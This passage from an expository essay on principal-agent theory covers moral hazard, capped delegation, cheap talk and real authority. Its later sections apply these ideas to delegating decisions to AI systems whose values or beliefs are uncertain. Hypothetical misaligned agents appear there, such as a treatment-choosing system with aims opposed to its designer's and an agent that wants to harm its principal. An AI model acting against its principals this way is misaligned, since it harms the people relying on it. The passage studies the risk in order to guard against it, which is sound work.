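This works only for pairs of utility functions from a particular family, which Ross considers important but very limited. For other pairs, a fee that gets the agent to choose well usually shares the risk badly. There is no conflict if everyone would prefer the same project whatever their attitude to risk, but then the principal has little need for a fee designed to guide the agent's choice.

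Similarity also depends on shared beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks strong demand has a probability of 0.4, while the principal still thinks it is 0.5. Under the third fee, the agent's expected utility from the risky project falls to slightly below 4.53, so he chooses the safe one again. The principal might then be able to change his choice by discussing demand with him instead of offering a new contract.

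### Effort that the principal can't see

The nearly flat wage succeeds because the agent doesn't care which project he runs, but in most work the agent prefers some acts to others. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studies an agent whose act is his level of effort. More effort raises the output, but the agent dislikes effort, so his utility is v(f) minus the disutility of his effort. The principal observes only the output.

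When an agent cares how much work he does, the consequences of his acts have to include that work. Suppose a repairman can service a machine thoroughly or barely look at it. In some states the machine will run perfectly either way, and his fee will be the same. If the consequence were only the fee, the two acts would be equally good for him in those states, but he would much rather have the fee without the work. By Joyce's test, the description is therefore incomplete. A fuller description would be "a fee of 20 after a thorough service", which only one of his acts can produce. The principal doesn't care how tired he is, so a coarser description is enough for her.

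Savage's theorem would again require preferences over impossible acts, such as working hard in some states and not in others. This is impossible because the repairman has to choose his effort before he knows the state. Economists can mostly ignore this problem because they assume a utility function for the agent instead of deriving it from his preferences.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort a equals the average time before the machine breaks down, and the output is the time it actually runs. His utility from a payment f is 2√f − a², and the principal is risk-neutral. Suppose she wants to maximise her expected utility plus half of his.

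If the principal could see the repairman's effort, she would pay him a fixed fee of 1/4 on condition that he sets a = 1. Because she can't, he would take the fixed fee and do nothing. The best fee is then (1/4 + w/2)², which rises at an increasing rate with output. He sets a = 1/2, so the machine runs for half as long on average, and the weighted total falls from 3/4 to 9/16. The repairman's utility rises from 0 to 3/4, because he is paid more on average and works less, while the principal's falls from 3/4 to 3/16.

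The fee gives the repairman a reason to work by making him bear a risk that the principal could have borne at no cost. Holmstrom shows that pay should differ from the efficient sharing of risk in proportion to how strongly the output suggests more or less effort, and that any further information about effort is useful, however imperfect.

Hart and Holmstrom note in *The theory of contracts* that the principal knows the agent's preferences, so she knows how hard he will work even though she can't watch him. When the machine breaks down early, she should conclude that he was unlucky, yet she still pays him less. She has to commit to this in advance, because otherwise he would have no reason to work.

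### Dropping the states

Holmstrom's paper uses a reformulation by the economist James Mirrlees, which leaves out the states. It gives a probability distribution of outputs for each act, instead of a table of the output of each act in each state. The agent's choice of effort is then a choice between distributions.

Anyone who has the table can work out the distributions by adding up the probabilities of the states that lead to each output. But the distributions do not determine the table. If a repair succeeds with probability 0.8 when the repairman works and 0.4 when he slacks, many sets of states fit these figures, including the two below.

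| State | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds whatever he does | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Succeeds only if he works | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Succeeds only if he slacks | 0 | 0.08 |
| Fails whatever he does | 0.2 | 0.12 |

A principal who pays by results needs to know only the distributions, like the driver worried about her windscreen. The difference between the two possibilities matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular failure was the repairman's fault. If he slacked and the repair failed, the chance that it would have succeeded had he worked is 0.4/0.6, or two in three, under the first possibility and 0.48/0.6, or four in five, under the second.

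Holmstrom says in a footnote that one can always derive distributions from states but cannot always do the reverse, whereas in his later *Lecture Slides* (2016) he calls the two formulations mathematically equivalent. The repair example suggests one way to reconcile these remarks. It is easy to construct a set of states that fits the distributions, but not to recover the original set.

Hart and Holmstrom think formulating the problem with states is most natural but leads to less informative solutions. In a third formulation they describe, the agent chooses a distribution and incurs a cost that depends on it. This is the tidiest of the three, but it is harder to say what the agent is actually doing.

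Working with distributions also makes it easier to spot cases where output can reveal that the agent put in too little effort. Suppose output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and the principal wants an effort of 2. Any output below 2 would prove that the agent had done less. If she threatens a severe penalty for any such output, he will work as she wants and never have to pay it. Holmstrom excludes such cases by assuming, roughly, that effort changes how likely each output is but not which outputs are possible.

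### Delegation without payment

Often the principal can't use money to influence the agent. For example, a minister doesn't pay an adviser by the quality of each decision. The principal can still limit the options the agent may choose from. Holmstrom began the study of this problem in 1977.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm expanding into a new market. The local manager knows how much the firm should invest and headquarters doesn't, but he wants to build an empire, so he prefers to invest more. In the standard model, the state s is the investment that would be best for headquarters, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the firm invests d, headquarters loses (d − s)² and the manager loses (d − s − b)². The manager's preferred investment is therefore always higher than headquarters' by b, which economists call his bias.

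The utility of an investment here depends on the state, but we can remove this dependence by redescribing the consequence as the error, d − s. Whatever the state is, headquarters wants the error to be 0 and the manager wants it to be b.

If headquarters decides without any information, its best choice is 1/2, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the manager decide freely, he chooses s + b and the loss is always b². It can also let him choose any investment up to a cap of 1 − b. He then takes his favourite when s is below 1 − 2b, which costs headquarters b², and otherwise he invests as much as the cap allows. With the cap, the average loss is

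(1 − 2b)·b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

for any b up to 1/2.

| Arrangement | Average loss if b = 0.2 | Average loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters decides uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Manager decides freely | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Manager decides up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.3, letting the manager decide freely is worse than ignoring him, but delegating with a cap of 0.7 is better than either. With a bias of 0.5, the cap is also 0.5 and the manager always invests that amount, so delegating is no better than ignoring him.

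The cap should be the investment that headquarters would choose if it knew only that the manager wanted to invest at least that much. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states this condition for a more general model, and here it puts the cap at 1 − b. When b is 0.2, for example, the manager wants to invest at least 0.8 whenever s is at least 0.6. The average of the states from 0.6 to 1 is 0.8, so headquarters would choose 0.8 if it knew only that s was in that range.

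Headquarters doesn't need to know the probabilities to prefer this cap to no cap. When the cap changes the investment, the investment is still within b of s, so the loss is at most the b² that headquarters would suffer without the cap. The probabilities do affect whether another cap, or a different kind of restriction, would be even better.

Headquarters could instead forbid some investments in the middle, such as everything between 0.4 and 0.6. A manager whose favourite is 0.45 would then choose 0.4, which is closer to what headquarters wants, but one whose favourite is 0.55 would choose 0.6, which is further away. If all states are equally likely, these changes cancel out on average but make the error more variable, so a gap of width g raises the average loss by g²/12 in the states it affects. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* uses similar reasoning to explain why a principal who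 knows the agent's preferences should offer an unbroken range.

According to Ball and Gao, Holmstrom proved that such a range is optimal in the standard model. Later work extended the result to other probabilities and other kinds of bias. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) shows that the result holds when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned. If the bias varies a lot with the state, the result can fail, and the principal may do best to offer only two options.

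It also fails if headquarters has no idea how likely the states are and wants to minimize its worst possible loss. He and colleagues find that no fixed set of options can then improve on the better of full delegation and a fixed choice of 1/2, but that choosing the set at random can. If b is 1/2, both full delegation and the fixed choice have a worst loss of 1/4. If headquarters instead requires an investment of 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise allows anything from 1/2 to 1, the highest average loss in any state falls to 3/16, because the first rule does well in low states and the second in high ones.

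The best rule of this kind always allows one low default investment, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range whose limits are random. The manager leaves the default only when the market is good enough to justify a large increase. When the bias is small, this rule is only slightly better than full delegation. With b = 0.2, the paper's formula gives a worst loss of about 0.0393, compared with 0.04 under full delegation, so a firm might reasonably decide that a lottery isn't worth the trouble.

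### Asking the agent instead

Headquarters could also keep the decision and ask the manager what he knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse this kind of conversation, in which the better-informed person can say anything at no cost. If headquarters believed every report, the manager would exaggerate by b. In equilibrium, when each is responding as well as possible to the other, he reveals only which of several ranges the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it.)

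With b = 0.2, he can reveal at most whether s is below or above 0.1. Headquarters then invests 0.05 or 0.55, the middle of the range in each case. At s = 0.1 the manager would like to invest 0.3, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to misreport when s is lower or higher. The ranges are very unequal because a manager in a poor market will admit it only if exaggerating would lead to a much larger investment than even he wants.

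The average loss is 0.061, which is lower than the 0.083 from deciding uninformed but higher than the 0.04 from letting him decide. With b = 0.3, he can't credibly reveal anything, so headquarters gains nothing by asking him.

The economist Wouter Dessein proved a general version of this comparison in 2002. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) summarises his result as showing that full delegation is better than communication if the bias isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform example, delegation is better whenever b is below about 0.289. The principal loses something by giving up control, but she would lose more by keeping it, because the agent's reports would then be vague.

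As with Mei and Omar, the manager's choices alone don't show whether his values or his beliefs differ from headquarters'. A manager who shared headquarters' aims but overestimated every market by 0.2 would invest exactly as much as the empire builder, and the same cap would suit both.

### Giving the agent a reason to find out

In the delegation model so far, the agent already knows the state. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the principal and the agent must both make an effort to learn which of several projects are any good. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager's boss may have the right to overrule him, but if she has learned nothing about the projects, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

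If the principal keeps formal authority and learns about the projects, she chooses her favourite. If only the agent learns about them, she accepts his favourite. If she delegates formal authority to the agent, he chooses his favourite when he is informed and accepts her suggestion when only she is informed. Delegating formal authority therefore changes the choice only when both are informed and they disagree.

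The agent won't search very hard for a project if the principal is likely to overrule him. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth 80 to her on average, while her favourite gives him only 30% of the benefit he gets from his own. She has a 0.4 chance of becoming informed. His cost of searching rises with the square of his chance of success, and he would choose a chance of 0.6 if she never became informed.

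If she keeps authority, his search pays off only when she learns nothing, so he lowers his chance to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Her expected profit is

100 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.36 × 0.8) = 57.3.

If she delegates, the worst that can happen to him is that he finds nothing and has to take her suggestion. He searches harder, with a chance of 0.528, and her expected profit is

100 × (0.528 × 0.8 + 0.472 × 0.4) = 61.1.

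She should therefore delegate. But if her favourite gave him 80% of the benefit of his own, he would be less worried about ending up with it. His chance under delegation would rise only to 0.408, her profit would be 56.3, and she should keep authority. Aghion and Tirole find this in general too. An agent who trusts the principal's choices needs less authority of his own. (The example holds her chance of becoming informed fixed, whereas in their model she also looks less hard after delegating.)

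A busy principal can achieve something similar without formally delegating. If she supervises many people, she will rarely know enough to overrule any of them, which encourages them to take the initiative. The drawback is that she approves some projects she would have rejected if she had looked more closely.

Aghion and Tirole also give a simpler reason to delegate. People value control over some decisions and will accept a worse deal in other respects to get it. For example, an employer gains little by choosing an employee's haircut, but the employee may care a lot about it. Decisions with large effects on the rest of a firm, such as bargaining with unions, usually stay with headquarters.

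When the agent has to search for information, some bias can be useful. In Ball and Gao's model, the principal can encourage the agent to learn the state by forbidding the decision he would make in ignorance. If he has no bias, this is also the decision she would prefer in ignorance, so the ban hurts her too when he learns nothing. If he has a small bias, she can forbid his favourite decision while still allowing one close to hers. For some search costs, she therefore prefers a slightly biased agent to one who shares her values exactly.

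### Knowing how the agent's values differ

The delegation model assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias, b. This is a strong assumption, because an agent with a large bias has good reason to hide it. The models of payment likewise assume that she knows his utility function.

A small mistake about the manager's bias, b, adds little to headquarters' loss. If headquarters caps investment at 0.8 when b is really 0.3, its average loss is 0.057, compared with 0.054 under the best cap. Mistaking the direction of the bias adds more. If the manager wants to invest 0.2 less than headquarters does, the cap never affects him and the average loss is 0.04, whereas a minimum investment of 0.2 would have reduced it to 0.029.

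Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that Dessein's result comparing delegating with asking may fail if the size or direction of the conflict depends on something only the agent knows. They tested such a case in a laboratory, where a worker knew the state and a manager didn't. The first figure in each cell is the manager's payoff and the second is the worker's.

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
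|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The manager and the worker want the same project in the first three states and opposite ones in the fourth. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then choose, or let him choose from the projects she allows. Suppose the first three states each have probability 0.2 and the fourth has 0.4. If the worker always picks what is best for himself, the manager expects 60 from allowing all three projects, 70 from forbidding C, and 64 from allowing only A. Forbidding C, which works like a cap, costs her 90 in the third state, where both prefer C, but gains her 70 in the fourth, which is twice as likely.

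Managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But many kept the decision and asked for a message, and how often they did so had no clear relation to the chance of conflict. Keeping the decision was more reasonable than it looks, because messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests were aligned and mostly misled the manager only in the fourth state. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few managers who take messages at face value may be enough to produce this, because even a selfish worker then gains by keeping the messages for the first three states clear.

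## Delegating when the agent's values are uncertain

In the delegation models of the last section, headquarters knew how far the manager's aims differed from its own. Someone who leaves decisions to an AI system often doesn't know this, and may not know what the system believes either. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann and colleagues use Savage's separation of acts from utilities to work out when such a person should delegate anyway. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the version published in July 2026 has the same main theorem and examples.

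People often delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs. A client may use a financial adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, and a patient may rely on a doctor who spends less time on her case than she would like. They do so because they expect the agent to make better decisions than they would make alone. Whether to delegate therefore depends on how similar the two sets of values are, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and the agent's reach, the paper's term for the range of decisions he is able to face.

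### An agent with the same values

Suppose first that the agent has the principal's utilities, and she is unsure only about his beliefs. Each state then has to describe what he believes, along with everything else she is unsure about. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask when she should be willing to let him make any decision at all on her behalf. Their answer is a condition called total trust. She totally trusts him if, for any quantity X and any number t, learning that his estimate of X is at least t would make her own estimate at least t. In symbols,

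E_P[X | E_Q[X] ≥ t] ≥ t,

where E_P[X] is the average value of X according to her probabilities, and E_Q[X] is the average according to his. Dorst and colleagues prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision exactly when she totally trusts him.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two states, which we can think of as the two ways a coin could have landed. The principal hasn't seen the coin and thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The agent saw it, but not clearly. If it landed heads, he gives heads a probability of 0.8, and if it landed tails, he gives tails a probability of 0.9. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1. The principal's expected winnings from either bet are $0, but the agent will always bet on the side that came up, so she expects to win $1 if she lets him choose.

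An example shows why total trust is necessary. Suppose she would estimate X at only $9 if she learned that his estimate was at least $10. She could then face a choice between X and a guaranteed payment of just under $10. He would choose X in exactly the cases where she would prefer the payment, so she should take the payment without asking him.

A principal can trust an agent's probabilities for events and still expect to lose by letting him decide. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three states. If the principal learned that the agent was confident of any event, she would become at least as confident of it. A gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three states. The agent would accept it whichever state was true, because he would expect to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6 respectively. But the principal gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.26 if he accepts.

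A person can also learn from an agent she should not delegate to. Suppose he gives heads a probability of 0.2 whenever the coin lands heads and 0.8 whenever it lands tails. She could work out the result from his probabilities, but he would lose every bet.

Total trust doesn't require her to adopt his probabilities when she learns them, which is a stricter condition that philosophers call Reflection. In the original coin example, if she learned that he gave heads a probability of 0.8, she would be certain of heads, because he would have given it only 0.1 if the coin had landed tails. Total trust can hold here without Reflection because the agent isn't sure of his own opinions. When the coin has landed heads, he thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it landed tails, and if it had landed tails, he would have different opinions. If an agent is certain of his own opinions, delegating every decision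 to him requires Reflection.

### An agent whose values are unknown

Suppose the principal is unsure about the agent's utilities as well. In each state, the agent has some probabilities Q and some utilities v, which together we call his type. The principal's probabilities P include her probability for each type he might be.

For example, Rosa hires a cook who can tell by smell whether an egg is good. She doesn't know whether he has her utilities or those of Hugo, who hates washing up. With either set of utilities, he will break the sixth egg into the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten. As we saw earlier, knowing in advance whether the egg is good raises Rosa's expected utility from 93 to 98, so she should let him decide.

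But she shouldn't let him decide everything. If the choice is between a guaranteed six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash and a guaranteed five-egg omelette without one, a cook with Hugo's utilities will choose the second. Rosa prefers the first, and the cook's sense of smell doesn't help her because both outcomes are certain.

Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 3.4, shows that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent exactly when, whatever the agent's type, he strictly prefers one act to another whenever she would on learning his type. It follows that if he thinks one event is more likely than another, she must think the first at least as likely as the second once she knows his type.

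The proof works by splicing acts together:

1. Suppose the agent might be of a type for which the condition fails, and let T be the event that he is. On learning T, the principal would prefer act a to act b, but an agent of this type prefers b.
2. Take any third act c. Let a* have the same consequences as a if T is true and as c if it is false, and let b* have the same consequences as b if T is true and as c if it is false.
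3. An agent of this type is certain of his own beliefs and values, so he is certain that T is true. He therefore prefers b* to a*.
4. If he is of any other type, his choice makes no difference, because both spliced acts have the consequences of c.
5. So letting him choose between a* and b* is worth the same to the principal as b*. Choosing a* herself is better by P(T)·(E_P[u∘a | T] − E_P[u∘b | T]), which is positive.

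Without splicing, delegating to him might lose her something if he is of one type but gain her more if he is of another. The spliced acts differ only when he is of the type she disagrees with, so no gain from another type can make up for the loss. Conversely, if she would agree with him whatever his type, he always makes the choice she would make if she knew his type, and she can't do better by choosing without knowing it.

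Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. The theorem does let the agent have preferences where the principal is indifferent. For example, the cook might prefer to use a copper pan while Rosa doesn't mind which he uses. But this freedom disappears if some acts depend on the spin of a wheel with enough slots, because the cook would then accept a tiny extra chance of a ruined omelette to use the copper pan, and Rosa wouldn't. With such a wheel, his utilities must be a rescaling of hers, and his probabilities must be the ones she would have on learning his type.

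### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, which may be a poor description of AI systems. It also needs four more specific conditions. The agent must be certain of his own beliefs and values, a condition the paper calls clarity. For any two acts and any event, the set of acts must include the spliced act that follows one if the event occurs and the other if it doesn't. The set must also include two constant acts, one of which the principal prefers to the other. Finally, an agent who is indifferent between two acts must have some chance of choosing either.

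The coin example shows that the theorem's conclusion is false without clarity. The principal totally trusts the agent, although he isn't sure of his own beliefs. Suppose a bet wins $1 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she learned that he gave heads a probability of 0.8, she would be certain of heads and accept the bet. He would refuse it, because his expected payoff in dollars is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. They disagree about the bet even though she is willing to delegate every decision to him.

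The condition about indifference rules out agents who don't care about a choice that matters to the principal, since they will sometimes choose the act she likes less. The proof also needs the unstated assumption that how the agent breaks ties carries no information about the state. An indifferent agent who always happened to pick the act that turned out better would be well worth delegating to.

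The other two conditions are awkward for Herrmann and Levinstein, who object to impossible acts, although Herrmann and colleagues call Savage's theory "very useful for some purposes". The delegation theorem uses fewer impossible acts than Savage's theory does. It needs only two constant acts, like Gaifman and Liu's version of that theory. The delegation theorem uses them only for its conclusion about probabilities, where they supply the prizes for bets on events.

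Splicing is more important to the proof. Rosa can't arrange for one breakfast if the cook secretly hates washing up and another if he doesn't. If we allow only acts that somebody could perform, one half of the theorem still holds, and she should delegate every decision if she would agree with the cook whatever his type. The converse also holds if she already knows his type, because the proof then doesn't need splicing, so if she should delegate every available decision, she must agree with him about the available acts. But if she doesn't know his type, she may be right to delegate every available decision even though he would choose badly with Hugo's utilities, as long as she expects to gain more from his other choices.

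Some real decisions do have the spliced form, though. Suppose Rosa asks the cook whether she should dismiss any cook who turns out to hate washing up. His answer matters only if he hates washing up, and in that case she shouldn't trust it. So rejecting impossible acts weakens the theorem without making it irrelevant.

### Bets on the rain

A principal can tolerate more disagreement if she delegates only a narrow range of decisions. Suppose an agent who shares her values will decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She doesn't yet know the price. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, and expects the agent's probability to be either 0.6 or 0.4. She also thinks his probabilities are far too cautious. She would be certain of rain if she learned that he had said 0.6, and certain that it would stay dry if he had said 0.4.

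The agent buys a ticket if the price is no higher than his probability. The table gives the principal's expected gain for three prices.

| Price | She decides alone | He decides | She decides after hearing his probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

Letting him decide is at least as good as deciding alone at any price, and better at prices between $0.40 and $0.60. But they would disagree about some tickets. If he says 0.6 and the price is $0.90, she would want the ticket and he would refuse it.

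This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the decisions are only about rain. Splicing would add a decision about whether to accept a $0.90 ticket that is valid only if the agent's probability is 0.6. The principal expects to gain $0.05 from accepting it, but the agent would turn it down. If such a ticket might be offered, she shouldn't let him decide everything.

*Local Trust*, a blog post that draws on the work of Dorst and colleagues, uses the same example to explain how people trust experts on some questions but not others. A weather service deserves trust about tomorrow's rain but not about share prices in ten years. In another example, a forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain, and the listener concludes from what she knows about the forecaster that the chance is 70%. She would rather use the forecaster's probability than her original one, but combining the forecast with her own information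 is better still.

The last column of the table shows the same thing, since hearing the agent's probability and then deciding is never worse for the principal than letting him decide. She therefore has little reason to delegate to an agent who shares her values if she can consult him without effort or delay. She has more reason to delegate when decisions come too fast for her to consider each one, or when the agent's values differ from hers and would give him a reason to mislead her, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

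*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) finds a similar condition for a single yes-or-no decision. A principal designs an algorithm that makes a public prediction, then either acts on it or leaves the decision to an agent who has private information and perhaps different aims. Delegating is best exactly when the principal would make the same decision as the agent if she had his information. In the rain bets, too, letting the agent decide is strictly better only at prices where she would make the same choices after hearing his probability.

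Herrmann and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable even when AI systems are very capable. This slightly overstates what the theorem supports. Full automation means handing over every decision that actually arises, whereas the theorem is about every decision that could be constructed from the available acts, and most of those will never arise. A principal deciding whether to automate needs to know how likely the harmful decisions are to arise and how bad they would be. The theorem does show that she can't rule them out just because the agent is competent.

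### Scoring an agent in advance

Herrmann and colleagues next consider a principal who must choose whether to delegate before she knows which decisions will come up. To keep the problem manageable, they consider only gambles that someone can accept or reject, where rejecting always yields nothing. The principal assigns a probability to each gamble she might face.

The paper adapts its measure of loss, L, from Konek's *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (2023). In this setting, the measure penalises accepting a gamble that loses money and rejecting one that would have won. L is the average size of these errors. When the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, the paper recommends that she delegate if his L is no higher than hers.

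We can check this rule against expected utility. Let W be the winnings from accepted gambles, M the winnings missed by rejecting gambles, and A the losses from accepted gambles, all averaged using the principal's probabilities and measured in her utilities. Expected utility is W − A, while

L = M + A = (W + M) − (W − A).

The first bracket is the total available to someone who never makes a mistake, and it is the same for everyone who faces the same gambles. The second is expected utility. So L ranks the principal and the agent exactly as expected utility does.

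L no longer works if the agent would face different gambles, because the total available then differs too. This is where reach comes in. An AI system might have options that people lack, or might get into situations that they wouldn't, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The paper therefore subtracts the winnings to get a net score,

S = L − W = M + A − W,

where lower is better. The principal should delegate if the agent's S on the gambles he would face is no higher than hers on the gambles she would face.

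The score S can rank people differently from expected utility, even when they face the same gambles. Missing a gain of $10 raises M by 10 and lowers W by 10, so it worsens the score by 20, while accepting a loss of $10 worsens it by only 10. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win $10 or lose $15. A principal who rejects it has M = 5 and a score of 5. An agent who accepts it has A = 7.5 and W = 5, so his score is 2.5, which is better. Under the paper's rule, she should delegate to him, although he loses her $2.50 on average.

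The worked examples in the paper mostly use a different score, which also counts losses avoided by rejecting gambles as gains. This score ranks people as expected utility does when they face the same gambles, but not reliably when their gambles differ. For example, an agent who refused a thousand terrible gambles would have an excellent score without having earned anything.

The paper describes a simpler solution before introducing the scores. The principal can compare the expected utility of her decisions on the gambles she would face with that of the agent's decisions on the gambles he would face.

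### The box examples

The paper illustrates the scores with a principal, Alice, and an agent, Bob, who decide whether to open boxes. In the first example, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and leaving it closed is worth 0. Alice would open it, because she expects to gain 2. Before deciding, Bob can look into a second box and see one of the two values that the first box doesn't contain. But he is equally likely to value opening the first box at 4 more than its contents or at 3 less.

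The paper describes Bob's utility as Alice's plus a constant, but its calculation adds the constant only when he opens the box. Adding it to every consequence would never change his choice, as we saw with the cook's utilities. It is clearer to say that Bob either likes or dislikes opening boxes.

If Bob likes opening boxes, he opens this one whatever he has seen, so delegating is worth 2 to Alice. If he dislikes it, he opens the box only after seeing the −5 elsewhere. This happens in half the cases where the box contains 3 and half the cases where it contains 8, so delegating is worth ½ × (3 + 8)/3 = 11/6. On average, delegating is worth 23/12, or about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 that Alice gets without delegating.

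The paper is therefore right that Alice shouldn't delegate, but the decision is much closer than it appears from the paper's scores of −2 for her and −0.92 for Bob. The paper's score for Bob leaves out two of his correct decisions. If he had no feelings about opening boxes, delegating would be worth 7/3. His information is therefore worth 1/3 to Alice, and his different values reduce the value of delegating by 5/12.

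If Alice had many such boxes to open, she could try both arrangements and see which did better, as the longer version of the paper suggests. But an average difference of 1/12 is hard to detect when a single box can be worth anything from −5 to 8. She would need to open about 27,000 boxes under each arrangement before the difference was twice its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance).

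In the second, more troublesome example, the box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would leave it closed, because opening it loses $12.50 on average. Bob again looks into another box and rules out one value, but his utility for a gain is its square root and his utility for a loss is minus the square root of its size. Alice pays him $50 if she delegates.

| Value Bob rules out | Bob's expected utility from opening | Average contents | Does Bob open? |
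|---|---|---|---|
| −$400 | 10 | $116.67 | yes |
| $25 | 1.67 | −$25 | yes |
| $100 | 0 | −$50 | no |
| $225 | −1.67 | −$91.67 | no |

Each row has probability 1/4, so delegating is worth (116.67 − 25)/4 = 275/12, or about $22.90, before the $50 fee. After the fee, Alice loses about $27 on average, so she shouldn't delegate, although the paper says she should.

Its figures for this example are inconsistent. The main text gives scores of −150/12 for Alice and −700/12 for Bob, while the appendix gives 750/12 and −400/12. The main text's score for Bob is correct only if he is paid no fee. The appendix includes the fee, but only when he opens the box, and doesn't count it as a loss when the box contains $100 or $225. Its score for Alice also contains an arithmetic error. Even if Alice pays Bob only when he opens the box, delegating loses her 25/12, or about $2.08, on average.

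Herrmann and colleagues say that Bob's aversion to risk protects Alice from the loss of $400 in this example, but this also seems wrong. His utility function shrinks large losses as well as large gains. To Alice, losing $400 is 16 times as bad as gaining $25 is good, but to Bob it is only four times as bad. This is why he opens the box after ruling out $25, when the average of its possible contents is negative. An agent with the same information and Alice's own values would open it only after ruling out −$400, which would be worth $29.17 to her. Bob's different values therefore cost her about $6.25. An agent's different attitude to risk could still help a principal, but this example doesn't show it.

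In the third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and utilities, and Bob has no extra information. The only difference is that Bob can reach two more boxes.

| Box | Possible contents | Average | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Each person faces one of the boxes within reach, chosen at random, and leaves box 3 closed. Alice expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 if she decides for herself and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 if she delegates. She should delegate, as the paper says, for any fee below 1.23. The paper's scores differ by 1.46, so anyone who treated that difference as money would be willing to pay too much.

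This example uses only one of two senses of reach, in that Bob meets better problems than Alice but doesn't choose which. If each could choose a box, Alice would get 2 from box 1 and Bob would get 5 from box 5, so delegating would be worth even more.

An agent's ability to reach better options can outweigh very large differences in values. Suppose Bob wanted to harm Alice but had to open either box 4 or box 5. He would open box 4, which is still worth 2.5 to her, more than any box she can reach herself. This depends on Bob having no options that are bad for Alice. If he could also open box 3, he would choose that instead, and an agent with more options will usually have more harmful ones too.

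### Misjudging the agent

All these calculations use the principal's own probabilities for what the agent is like. If she is wrong about him, a decision to delegate can be rational and still turn out badly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how people misjudge the alignment of AI systems and shows how this can distort delegation.

In its model, the best action for a user depends on the situation and on her own taste, and her loss is the square of the distance from that action. She can let an AI system act, spend attention learning about the situation before she acts, or act without learning about it. Suppose the situation varies with a standard deviation of 1, so her average loss is 1 if she acts without learning about it. Suppose also that the system knows the situation but acts for somebody with different tastes. If she thinks their tastes differ by 0.5, she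 expects to lose only 0.25 by delegating, so she delegates. If the difference is really 1.5, she loses 2.25.

A principal who doesn't trust her own probabilities could look at the best and worst cases instead. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) does this for an AI system that makes a risky decision, such as whom to treat, and whose aims may match the designer's or oppose them. If the designer doesn't limit how informative the system's data can be, any improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount.

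Suppose treatment would help 50 patients out of 100 and harm the other 50 by the same amount, and exactly 50 must be treated. The designer can choose them at random or let a system choose. Choosing at random gains nothing on average. A system that shares the designer's aims would treat the 50 patients who benefit, for a gain of 50, while a system with opposed aims would treat the 50 who are harmed, for a loss of 50. A designer who maximised expected utility would delegate if she thought the system more likely than not to share her aims. One who cared only about the worst case would choose at random.

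The designer can do better by controlling what the system knows. In a later draft, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) find that the best restrictions are asymmetric. For example, the designer might allow data that identify patients whom treatment would help, but limit data that identify patients it would harm. Rosa made no such distinction with the cook, because in the omelette problem his sense of smell could only help her. If he might want to ruin her breakfast, she would have to consider what else he could do once he knew which egg was rotten.

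## AI systems as delegated agents

Herrmann and colleagues describe an AI system as having its own probabilities and utilities, much as Savage would describe a cook. Most AI research instead uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. At each step the system observes a state, performs an action and receives a reward.

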